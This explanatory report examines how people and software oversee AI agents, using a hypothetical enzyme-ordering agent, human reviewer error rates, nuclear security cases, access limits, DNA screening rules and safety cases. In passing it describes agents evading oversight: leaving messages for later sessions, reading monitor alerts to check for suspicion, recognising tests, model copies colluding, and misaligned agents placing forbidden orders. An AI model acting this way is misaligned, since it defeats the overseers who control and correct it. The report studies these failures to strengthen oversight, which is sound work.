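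Some participants, chosen at random, had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They accepted more wrong figures than the other participants but rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. A laboratory's order form could have a similar effect if approval took one click and refusal required a written explanation.

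The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Only 21 per cent accepted a correct figure that looked wrong without specialist knowledge.

A researcher approving the enzyme agent's orders might likewise notice a wrong delivery address but miss a harmful sequence. If a monitor flagged 90 per cent of harmful orders and the researcher recognised 31 per cent of those, the two together would stop only 28 per cent (0.9 × 0.31). The 31 per cent comes from a very different task, so this only illustrates how a weak reviewer can make a good monitor much less useful.

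Experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check the AI's advice properly. But experts can still be misled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

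Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a 75 pence bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small, so a biologist who would be held responsible for a dangerous order might have a stronger reason to check.

Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. Beck and colleagues did not assign these attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the participants answered the survey that measured them. The result therefore only weakly supports choosing sceptics as reviewers, and it is no evidence that warning reviewers about the dangers of AI would improve their checking.

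### Attention to rare signals

More than half of the scored figures in that experiment were wrong, so participants had plenty of practice finding errors. A person who approves an agent's orders may see hundreds of harmless ones before a harmful one.

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

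False alarms can make the problem worse, as they may have done at Y-12, a site in Tennessee where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. In July 2012 three protesters cut through fences there and reached the uranium building. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the alarms worked, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another, operating a camera that showed the intruders, did not notice them. Guards who heard hammering on the wall thought it was maintenance work.

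A senior security official told the inspectors that false alarms and makeshift replacements for broken equipment may have made the guards complacent. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) reports that a new system had raised the number of false and nuisance alarms by nearly 25 per cent. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) says the new system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one. The 2015 figure is probably more reliable because that audit examined the system in more detail.

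At Y-12, just over 35 per cent of the alarms that operators handled over 27 months were false or nuisance alarms. Staying attentive would be much harder with the monitor in the earlier example, which raised about 1,000 false alarms and only 9 real ones. Y-12 also had a broken camera and poor communication, so the case cannot show how much of the failure was due to false alarms.

### A hundred hours of alarms a day

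Suppose a company's monitor raises 1,000 alarms a day and a person needs six minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 100 hours a day. If each reviewer can check carefully for six hours a day, the company needs 17 reviewers.

Five reviewers can check only 300 of the 1,000 alarms raised each day, so the backlog grows by 700 a day. After ten days, 7,000 alarms are waiting. If the reviewers take the oldest first, a new alarm then waits more than three weeks, and the agent could do serious damage before anyone checks the alarm.

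The five reviewers could instead spend 1.8 minutes on every alarm. This is better only if they don't miss too much by hurrying. If full checks recognise 90 per cent of harmful actions, using them on a random 300 of the 1,000 alarms catches 27 per cent of the harmful actions. Hurried checks on all 1,000 catch more if they recognise over 27 per cent. That seems likely for a wrong address, and less likely for a sequence the reviewer has to look up.

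The evidence on whether extra time makes reviewers more accurate is mixed. Beck and colleagues found almost no direct correlation between the time participants took and their accuracy, but slower participants were more accurate once the analysis adjusted for other differences between people. More time probably helps only a reviewer who knows what to look for.

Asking people to approve everything can make approval less reliable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve after many requests. An engineer who clicks through 200 requests at three seconds each spends ten minutes and reads very little. In the same ten minutes, the engineer could spend two minutes on each of the five most consequential requests.

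### How people supervise agents in practice

By default, the coding agent Claude Code asks for approval before it acts, but experienced users are more likely than new ones to let it run without any manual approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

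But experienced users also interrupted more often. They interrupted about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. If so, fewer approvals need not mean worse oversight, because people are focusing their attention where they expect problems.

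The interruption figures do not show that users would catch a harmful action. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Anthropic does not list suspected harm among the common reasons. People who disliked working this way may also have stopped using the product, so the experienced users may not show how new users change with practice.

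People also supervise agents less on complex tasks. In Anthropic's wider sample of tool calls by its customers' agents, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical.

Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification, and does so more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions are useful when an agent is unsure which of two enzymes the researcher meant, but a misaligned agent that wanted to place a forbidden order would have no reason to ask.

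Human approval may be most useful for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls in Anthropic's data appeared irreversible, so people who approved only those would get 8 requests per 1,000 calls. Claude classified the calls for Anthropic, often without seeing the customer's whole system, so the true share could be different. A laboratory's agent might also take irreversible actions more often, because almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where users can often reverse a bad change.

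People who can refuse an approval request may still grant it, just as OpenAI's on-call staff let their test continue after the alert in June.

### The two-person rule

Nuclear weapons organisations have long worried about relying on one person. *Two-man rule*, from President and the Bomb, explains that American rules require at least two people at many stages of work on nuclear weapons. The US Air Force says the rule is meant to stop a lone person from carrying out an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure. In missile silos, the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed.

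The rule is powerful if the two people fail independently. If one person in 100 would misuse their access, the chance that both members of a randomly chosen pair would do so is then one in 10,000. With a correlation of only 0.1 between them, the chance rises to about one in 920, by the earlier formula for two monitors.

People's failures can be closely linked. In 2004, only two managers together could open a vault at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. According to Bunn and Sagan, thieves kidnapped both managers' families, forced the managers to help, and took £26 million. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which conspiracies of several insiders accounted for about 10 per cent of the crimes.

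Organisations therefore try to choose reliable people as well. Personnel reliability programmes screen staff before they get access to dangerous material, then watch for warning signs, including drug abuse, personal crises and changing political loyalties. These programmes miss people too. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee at a Russian nuclear facility, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

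Colleagues may also ignore warning signs. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems. The behaviour of 97 per cent of them had already worried supervisors or coworkers, but the organisations had not acted on those concerns.

### When more guards mean less security

Even if two people are safer than one, ten may not be safer than two. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article by Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, warned that extra security forces at nuclear sites could increase the risk of an attack succeeding.

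Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, names three mechanisms in Sagan's argument. In a common-mode error, one failure defeats the whole system, as when an added guard is working with the attackers. Social shirking means guards do less because they expect others to do the work. Overcompensation means people who feel safer take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of these hypotheses. Common-mode errors could make a larger guard force less secure, and shirking made it less efficient.

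People can shirk without being lazy. In August 2007 an American B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its pilots believed were conventional. Sagan writes in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* that nobody double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. The plane sat on runways for more than 24 hours without the guards that nuclear weapons normally require.

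Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objected that the result of Sagan's shirking model depends on an assumed number. In that model, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If e is the effectiveness of each of n guards, and they otherwise fail independently, the chance that at least one stops an attack is:

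1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Bunn also tried versions in which each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table gives the chance of stopping an attack under each assumption.

| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
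| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, adding a third guard makes the site slightly less secure, and six guards are useless. With the mildest shirking, extra guards keep improving security until almost no improvement is left to make. Bunn says nobody has published data on which curve is right, and proposes using mock attacks to find out. He considers a total collapse in security implausible, since many facilities rely on large guard forces.

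He adds that a larger force can make a two-person rule possible. The benefit of an extra person therefore depends on their job as well as the size of the group. If three researchers are each asked to approve the enzyme agent's orders, each may assume the other two have read the sequence. The laboratory could instead make a biologist responsible for checking the sequence and a purchasing officer responsible for checking the supplier and address, and release the order only when both have signed. Neither could then assume that someone else was doing their check.

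### Which lessons carry over to agents?

Physical separation applies to AI agents almost unchanged. An agent cannot approve its own order if the approval must come from accounts it cannot reach, just as one officer cannot turn two distant keys. This works whatever the agent's aims are, but it fails if the agent finds the biologist's password or writes the only summary the biologist reads before signing.

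The danger of relying on others also applies to AI agents, because it arises among the people who work with them. Bunn and Sagan describe two offices of an American counterterrorism task force that had intercepted an army officer's emails to a foreign terrorist. Each office wrongly thought the other was monitoring him. He killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Similarly, a researcher might assume that the monitor has checked a sequence, while the engineers who run the monitor assume that the researcher will check it.

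Insiders can exploit what they know about security. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation. An agent that could read its monitor's alerts could similarly check whether it was under suspicion, so the laboratory should keep the agent from accessing them.

Screening depends much more on human motives and human lives. An agent has no debts or family crises for a supervisor to notice, and it may start each task with no memory of the last. The nearest equivalent is testing the model, but the model may recognise the tests. An agent also has no family to threaten, but prompt injection can have much the same effect as coercion, so a good record is incomplete protection for people and agents alike.

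Human conspirators have to find and trust one another, and so risk betrayal, but two copies of one model may share the same misaligned aim without ever communicating. Using one copy to approve the other's orders would therefore not amount to a two-person rule.

People get bored reviewing thousands of routine actions, which is a reason to have software monitor those and leave people the few that need judgement. It is less clear whether AI monitors become less thorough when a person will check their verdicts. A company could test this by comparing a monitor's detection rate with and without a message saying that a person will check.

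The same company should test its human reviewers by mixing harmless imitations of dangerous orders in with real orders. The reviewers must not know when to expect them. At Y-12, years before the break-in, managers at the security contractor learned the details of mock attacks up to three weeks in advance and passed them to the guards, who were then rated "outstanding".

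## What limits the harm if monitoring fails?

Monitors, auditors and human reviewers have to recognise a harmful action before they can stop it. Other safeguards limit what an agent can do even if no one recognises the harm. Some are part of the software around the agent, and others are outside it, such as the checks a supplier makes before shipping DNA.

A companion report to the Singapore Consensus covers the software safeguards. In it, Casper and Mindermann set out ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, traceable identity and interruptibility. They treat isolation mainly as part of least privilege. They call their findings exploratory because few developers and governments have settled on common practices.

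### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Organisations often set a program's permissions once and leave them unchanged. Casper and Mindermann recommend that an agent's permissions change as its task progresses, and that any extra access require explicit authorisation.

While the enzyme agent reads the literature, it needs a journal database but no way to spend money. Later it needs the protein design program. It needs the ordering page only after the researcher has approved ten designs, and then only for one supplier, one delivery address and a few hours. A misaligned agent that tried to place an order during the literature search would not have the password.

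The limit has to fit the harm. A cap of £500 per order would keep the cost of 30 bad orders to at most £15,000, which is useful if the agent confuses quantities. The cap would not stop a cheap order with dangerous contents. To prevent that, the laboratory could have a separate program reject any sequence not on the researcher's approved list.

Least privilege makes the agent slower. If the agent works around the clock and staff are present for 40 of the week's 168 hours, about three quarters of its requests for extra access will come when nobody is there to answer. An agent that discovers on Friday evening that it needs another database could lose the weekend waiting. Staff may be tempted to save time by granting all access at the start, which Huawei Cloud warns its customers against.

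Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, advises organisations to consider how much an agent can do, how reversible its actions are and how independently it works. By that standard, the enzyme agent's permission to place orders should be much more tightly limited than its permission to search journals. Chinese and American bodies give similar advice, but Casper and Mindermann note that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation.

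### Traceable identity

If the enzyme agent logs in with the researcher's password, the supplier's records will show only that the researcher placed an order. Traceable identity means other people can tell which agent acted, for whom and with what authority. The agent has its own identifier, and its credentials cover specific actions, expire after a set time and do not work for any other agent. The supplier could then see which agent placed the order and which researcher had authorised it to make one purchase by five o'clock.

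Parts of this system already exist. Casper and Mindermann report that ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests so that websites can verify that they came from the agent.

A signature can help staff find the agent that sent a harmful order and cancel its other orders, but it cannot stop the first one. Signatures would have helped Hugging Face identify its attackers in July only if the agents' requests had carried them, and an agent that leaves its approved channels may send unsigned requests. Signatures therefore protect best when the recipient refuses requests without them.

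The main drawbacks for the laboratory are administration and interruptions. If the researcher's authorisation expires while the agent is still working, the agent has to stop until she renews it. Some systems also create agents for small parts of a task and delete them afterwards. A laboratory that divided a project among 50 such agents would need to issue and withdraw 50 credentials automatically, and suppliers would have to accept those credentials.

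### Isolation

Isolation confines an agent to an environment where it can reach only selected files and network connections. Casper and Mindermann describe Anthropic's work on isolation, which combines limits on files with limits on the network. The file limits prevent an agent from changing sensitive system files, and the network limits prevent it from sending data out. If only one kind of limit is in place, an agent may be able to use the access it still has to get around that limit.

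The enzyme agent could do its reading and design work on a computer with no internet connection, using downloaded papers and a local copy of the design program. A separate program would send the approved designs to the supplier. The agent would miss papers published since the download and could not look up an unfamiliar error message. Letting it connect to one journal database would recover much of the lost usefulness but reopen one route to the outside.

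Laboratories can also isolate one session from the next. Tencent Cloud offers a service that runs each session on its own virtual machine and clears the memory at the end. This helps prevent instructions hidden in a website from influencing later projects, and makes it harder for agents to leave messages for later ones, as one of AISI's agents did. But the enzyme agent would forget that three variants failed on Monday and might propose them again on Tuesday unless someone had saved the results.

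These benefits disappear if the barrier is not really there, as in several of the 2026 incidents. Before giving the agent any work, the laboratory's staff should try to make forbidden connections from inside the environment and confirm that these attempts fail.

### Interruptibility

An agent is interruptible if people can safely pause, redirect or stop it and reverse its actions, and the agent cannot tamper with the controls. The laboratory's stop button should cancel the agent's ordering credential and shut down its program from a separate system. A message asking the agent to stop is not enough, because the agent could ignore it.

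People can sometimes restrict part of what an agent does without shutting it down entirely. Casper and Mindermann describe IBM's "containment ladder", which starts by slowing the agent's tool calls, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and in critical cases shuts it down permanently. For example, if an order looked odd, the laboratory could suspend purchasing while the design work continued.

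Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. The laboratory could therefore hold each order for 24 hours so that it can be cancelled before it is sent. The parcel would arrive after eight days instead of seven. Stopping an agent in the middle of a task may also lose unfinished calculations and, in an automated laboratory, spoil samples.

Interruptibility depends on monitoring more than the other measures do, since somebody usually has to notice a problem before stopping the agent. Access that expires every evening stops an agent that everyone has forgotten about, but not if the researcher renews the access out of habit.

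### A DNA order at the supplier

If the laboratory's own limits fail, the order still has to get past the supplier. The United States issued a national policy on 5 November 2026 that sets out what suppliers must do. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes four duties: checking the customer, screening the sequence, reporting flagged orders and keeping records.

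Suppose the enzyme agent orders its ten harmless designs from such a supplier. The supplier confirms that the university exists, that the researcher works there and that the delivery address is a laboratory. Screening software then compares the sequences with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Nine designs pass and go into production.

The tenth comes from a bacterium with a harmful relative, and the software flags it. An employee asks the researcher what the enzyme is for, reads her project description and releases the order. Under the new policy, the screening service also reports flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any unresolved concerns. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

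ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, guidance from the US health department, also recommends that customers who pass on DNA containing a sequence of concern verify the recipient and record the transfer. To follow it, the laboratory in this example would have to verify a colleague at another university before sending her such a sample.

GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* argues that records help investigators trace a threat back to its source, and that people who know this are less likely to misuse DNA. Records would be just as useful for tracing orders from agents but, like audits, may not deter a misaligned agent.

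Sequence screening examines the DNA being ordered, and a toxin gene has the same sequence whether a researcher, a misaligned agent or an outsider using prompt injection chose it. The supplier also controls the machines that make the DNA, so an agent cannot get it merely by being clever or persistent. Screening happens before any dangerous DNA is made, whereas an audit may come weeks after delivery.

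The identity check, like a developer's vetting, covers the laboratory but not its agent's aims. The follow-up question could also go to an inbox that the agent manages, and the agent might answer on the researcher's behalf. The laboratory can prevent this by giving the supplier the phone number of a biologist responsible for such questions.

### How far the rules bind suppliers

Screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a later White House framework that made buying from suppliers that screen orders a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. Suppliers could choose their own screening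 systems (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to revise or replace the framework.

The 2026 policy replaces much of this self-assessment with outside checks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards, will verify the screening services and test the suppliers. Researchers with federal life sciences funding, and their institutions, may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory), only from suppliers that meet the requirements. Violators can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

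The policy will take full effect in October 2027. Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but questions whether NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

The policy affects suppliers only through customers who receive federal funds. If the enzyme laboratory has a federal grant, it has to use a qualifying supplier, but a privately funded company does not. NTI notes that suppliers with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but nothing requires them to. Many of the largest suppliers already screen voluntarily, so privately funded orders may still go through the same checks.

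Congress could extend the duty to the whole market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would instruct the Secretary of Commerce to issue binding regulations. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on 29 January 2026 and that it would make suppliers screen both orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to combine the Senate bill with a House bill and pass the result early in 2027.

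The UK government published screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024, but following it is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. The proposal does not bind suppliers until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that requiring screening for access to the American market could also give suppliers abroad an economic incentive to screen, without an international agreement. This is plausible for a European company that sells to American universities, but a company without American customers would have little reason to change.

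Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, hopes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers. It also hopes legitimate customers will still get DNA cheaply and easily. The 80 per cent target measures the share of companies that screen, which can differ widely from the share of orders screened. If only 4 of 20 suppliers screened, but those 4 handled 90 per cent of orders, most orders would still be checked. That would protect well against an ordinary mistake, but much less well against someone who deliberately chose a supplier that didn't screen.

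Without waiting for legislation, the laboratory can protect itself from its own agent by giving it access only to suppliers that screen every order. This use of least privilege makes up for some of the missing screening coverage.

### Dangerous pathogens and remote laboratories

Separate rules cover dangerous pathogens and toxins that already exist in laboratories. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to keep or use one on the official list of "select agents" (a legal term unrelated to AI) generally has to register with the government. Anyone who will have access needs approval after an FBI security risk assessment. The laboratory must secure its stocks, keep an inventory, report any theft, loss or release, and get permission before transferring a listed pathogen to another registered laboratory.

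British law is similar. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, a laboratory must notify the government before it keeps or uses a listed substance. The police can require the laboratory to provide information about its security and the people with access, and the government can order it to exclude someone.

These rules authorise people and premises, so an agent cannot gain access just by writing a convincing request. It could fill in the transfer form, but a registered laboratory would still have to send the sample and an approved person would have to handle it. The rules also delay legitimate work. A vaccine researcher, for example, may have to wait for clearance before starting an experiment.

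A remotely run laboratory must follow the pathogen rules for anything it keeps. If it receives federal life sciences funding, it must also follow the new policy when it buys DNA. But these rules are not a general system for deciding who may send it experiments, and its operator appears to have wide discretion over which customers to accept.

National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* describes a proposed US rule, published on 26 October 2026, that would restrict certain American transactions with foreign companies developing "cloud lab infrastructure", among other technologies. The rule is meant to control investment and does not cover which customers a laboratory may serve. The public can comment until 7 December.

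An operator could voluntarily adopt the DNA suppliers' four steps: verify each customer, compare the requested work with a list of restricted materials and procedures, telephone a responsible person about anything doubtful, and keep records. The equipment may also provide some protection. Under the new policy, a benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The same check would apply whether the job came from a remote customer or a researcher at the machine.

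### How these limits compare with monitoring

Unlike monitoring, these limits need no judgement about the agent's aims, but each one covers only the routes that somebody thought to close.

Suppose an agent could do harm by ten routes. A monitor might catch 90 per cent of harmful actions on every route. Permissions might instead close nine routes completely and leave the tenth open. They would prevent 90 per cent of mistakes if mistakes were spread evenly over the routes, but none of the harm from a misaligned agent that found the open one.

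The two kinds of safeguard work better together. In the earlier example, a company's agents made a million tool calls, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor raised 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose the company isolates the agents so that only 10,000 of those calls, including all 10 harmful ones, can affect anything outside. If the monitor checks only these calls and is as accurate as before, it will raise 9 real alarms and about 10 false ones. The company can reasonably leave the other calls unchecked because the isolation prevents them from doing harm outside, but it still has to make sure that the isolation holds.

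These barriers will not stop all harm. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital emergency preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

### When a model's weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor requests, ban users and withdraw the model. If it publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Researchers value public weights because they can study and adapt the model, but Casper and Mindermann warn that users can also remove its safeguards and run it without oversight.

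The table compares the two situations when the user of the public model also controls its tools.

| Safeguard | Weights on the developer's servers | Public weights and the user's own tools |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer maintains it | The user may be able to remove it |
| Monitoring | The developer can monitor every request | It happens only if the user sets it up |
| Least privilege and isolation | The customer sets limits, and the developer can add others | The user sets all the limits |
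| Interruption | The customer or the developer can stop the agent | Only the user, or whoever provides the computers, can stop it |
| DNA supplier's checks | They apply if the supplier takes part | No change |
| Rules on dangerous pathogens | They apply | No change |

Public weights need not put the enzyme laboratory in more danger from misalignment, because its researchers can run the model on their own computers, isolate it, restrict its tools and switch it off without asking the developer. The problem is misuse, because a user who wants to cause harm has no reason to set up these limits. The remaining barriers are controlled by other people, such as suppliers and the keepers of pathogen collections. In a cyber attack, no supplier can block the agent, so the victim has to rely on its own defences and on software makers fixing flaws quickly.

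Casper and Mindermann recommend that before developers publish a model, they retrain it for harmful purposes to find out what the worst-case user could do with it. They also recommend leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. This could make the model less useful for legitimate biology, and a user who has the missing material might be able to train the model on it.

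Keeping the most capable models private may only delay the arrival of comparable public ones. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann estimated that public models were 3 to 12 months behind the leading private ones on common benchmarks, with the gap varying by capability. If that gap holds, a public model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear between December 2026 and September 2027, before the American policy on DNA orders takes full effect.

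## What should be shown before an agent receives such a tool?

Permissions, isolation and suppliers' checks limit the harm an agent can do, but the laboratory still has to decide whether they limit it enough to give the enzyme agent an ordering account. It could set out its reasons in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. Unlike a test report, a safety case has to explain why the results justify the decision, so a critic can look for a faulty step in the argument.

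### The parts of a safety case

The table shows what the laboratory might write.

| Part | Example for the enzyme agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will complete no more than one harmful order in 100,000 |
| Conditions of use | This version of the model, one project, one approved supplier, and only DNA sequences on the researcher's list |
| Evidence | 3,000 trial orders without a harmful attempt, tests of the monitor on simulated harmful orders, and failed attempts to get out of the isolated environment |
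| Assumptions | The agent behaves in real use as it did in the trials, and the monitor and the tool limits rarely fail on the same order |
| Events that withdraw permission | A new model version, an unapproved order, a monitor that stops working, or a supplier that stops screening |

The claim should include a number, because nobody can test whether an agent is simply "safe". The conditions matter because 3,000 trial orders with one supplier show little about an agent that can buy from anyone. The assumptions need the most scrutiny, because the trial results support the claim only if the assumptions are true.

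The laboratory should decide before the project starts which events will lead it to withdraw permission, since a researcher who is two days from finishing will be tempted to explain a problem away. Developers have begun to do something similar. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, includes a section on observations that could change its assessment.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes several arguments a developer could make. For a weak model, the developer could argue that the model cannot cause catastrophic harm. For a more capable one, the developer would have to argue that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its capabilities that way. An agent with an ordering account can place a bad order, so the laboratory cannot use the first argument. AI control supports the argument about safeguards.

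### Estimating the remaining risk

Suppose a company wants its agents to carry out 100,000 tasks with an ordering tool. The agents made no harmful attempts in 3,000 trial tasks, so the company uses the 3/n rule to set an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the rate of harmful attempts. Its monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful attempts, and the limits on the tool fail to stop 10 per cent of the attempts the monitor misses.

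completed harmful acts = tasks × attempt rate × share missed × share not stopped

100,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

The agents would make up to 100 harmful attempts. If they made all 100, on average ten would get past the monitor and one of those would also get past the tool limits. If harmful acts happen independently and the average is one, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one and a 26 per cent chance of two or more.

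One harmful act in 100,000 tasks may be acceptable if it wastes £500, but not if it releases a dangerous organism. Whether that rate is acceptable also depends on the number of tasks. A laboratory that places 30 orders a month would take about 278 years to place 100,000, while a company with many agents might complete that many tasks in a day.

The estimate also assumes that the tool limits work equally well whether or not the monitor has missed an attempt. This would be false if the limits and the monitor relied on the same list of dangerous sequences, because both would miss a toxin gene that wasn't on the list. The table shows how much this matters, using the earlier formula for correlated misses.

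| Assumption | Completed harmful acts in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1 |
| Misses have a correlation of 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Misses have a correlation of 0.56 | 6 |
| The tool limits fail whenever the monitor does | 10 |
| Agents attempt harm in 1% of tasks, with independent misses | 10 |
| Agents attempt harm in 1% of tasks, and the tool limits fail whenever the monitor does | 100 |

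The correlation of 0.56 comes from AI models that judged the same answers. A monitor and a set of permissions work differently, so they may fail together less often, but an agent that obtained an administrator's password could disable both.

An error in the attempt rate could be even larger. At the 8.2 per cent rate in AISI's hacking challenge, 82 harmful acts would get through, although few customers would give agents such a task. If the company had no confidence in its trials, it could assume that every task includes a harmful attempt, and the two layers would then let through 1,000 acts. To let through only one, the layers would together have to miss no more than one attempt in 100,000. The company would need to run about 300,000 simulated attacks without a miss to show that with 95 per cent confidence.

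### OpenAI's proposal for training

Safety cases for AI are still at an early stage. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to eventually amount to a safety case, but calls that goal an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

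The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the proposal by 卜, describes the review process. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause every affected run.

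A run would also pause automatically if staff did not acknowledge a priority alert in time. This would help if nobody read the alert, but not if on-call staff let the test continue after an alert, as they did in June before the Hugging Face attack.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They would apply while a model learned to use laboratory software, but not when a laboratory later gave it a real account. OpenAI has since extended its reviews. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required models to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release.

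The people who write, criticise and approve these safety cases mostly work for OpenAI. The proposal would give auditors enough access to check the argument, but different companies could still accept very different standards of proof. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, OpenAI's chief executive wants developers to agree on how to test one another's safety cases for weaknesses.

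### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which come close to safety cases. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The argument therefore depends more on the models being aligned than on safeguards that would work if they were not. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

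METR has reviewed several of these reports. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak and thought that the model's ability to recognize tests might have distorted the alignment results. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, but a developer does not have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

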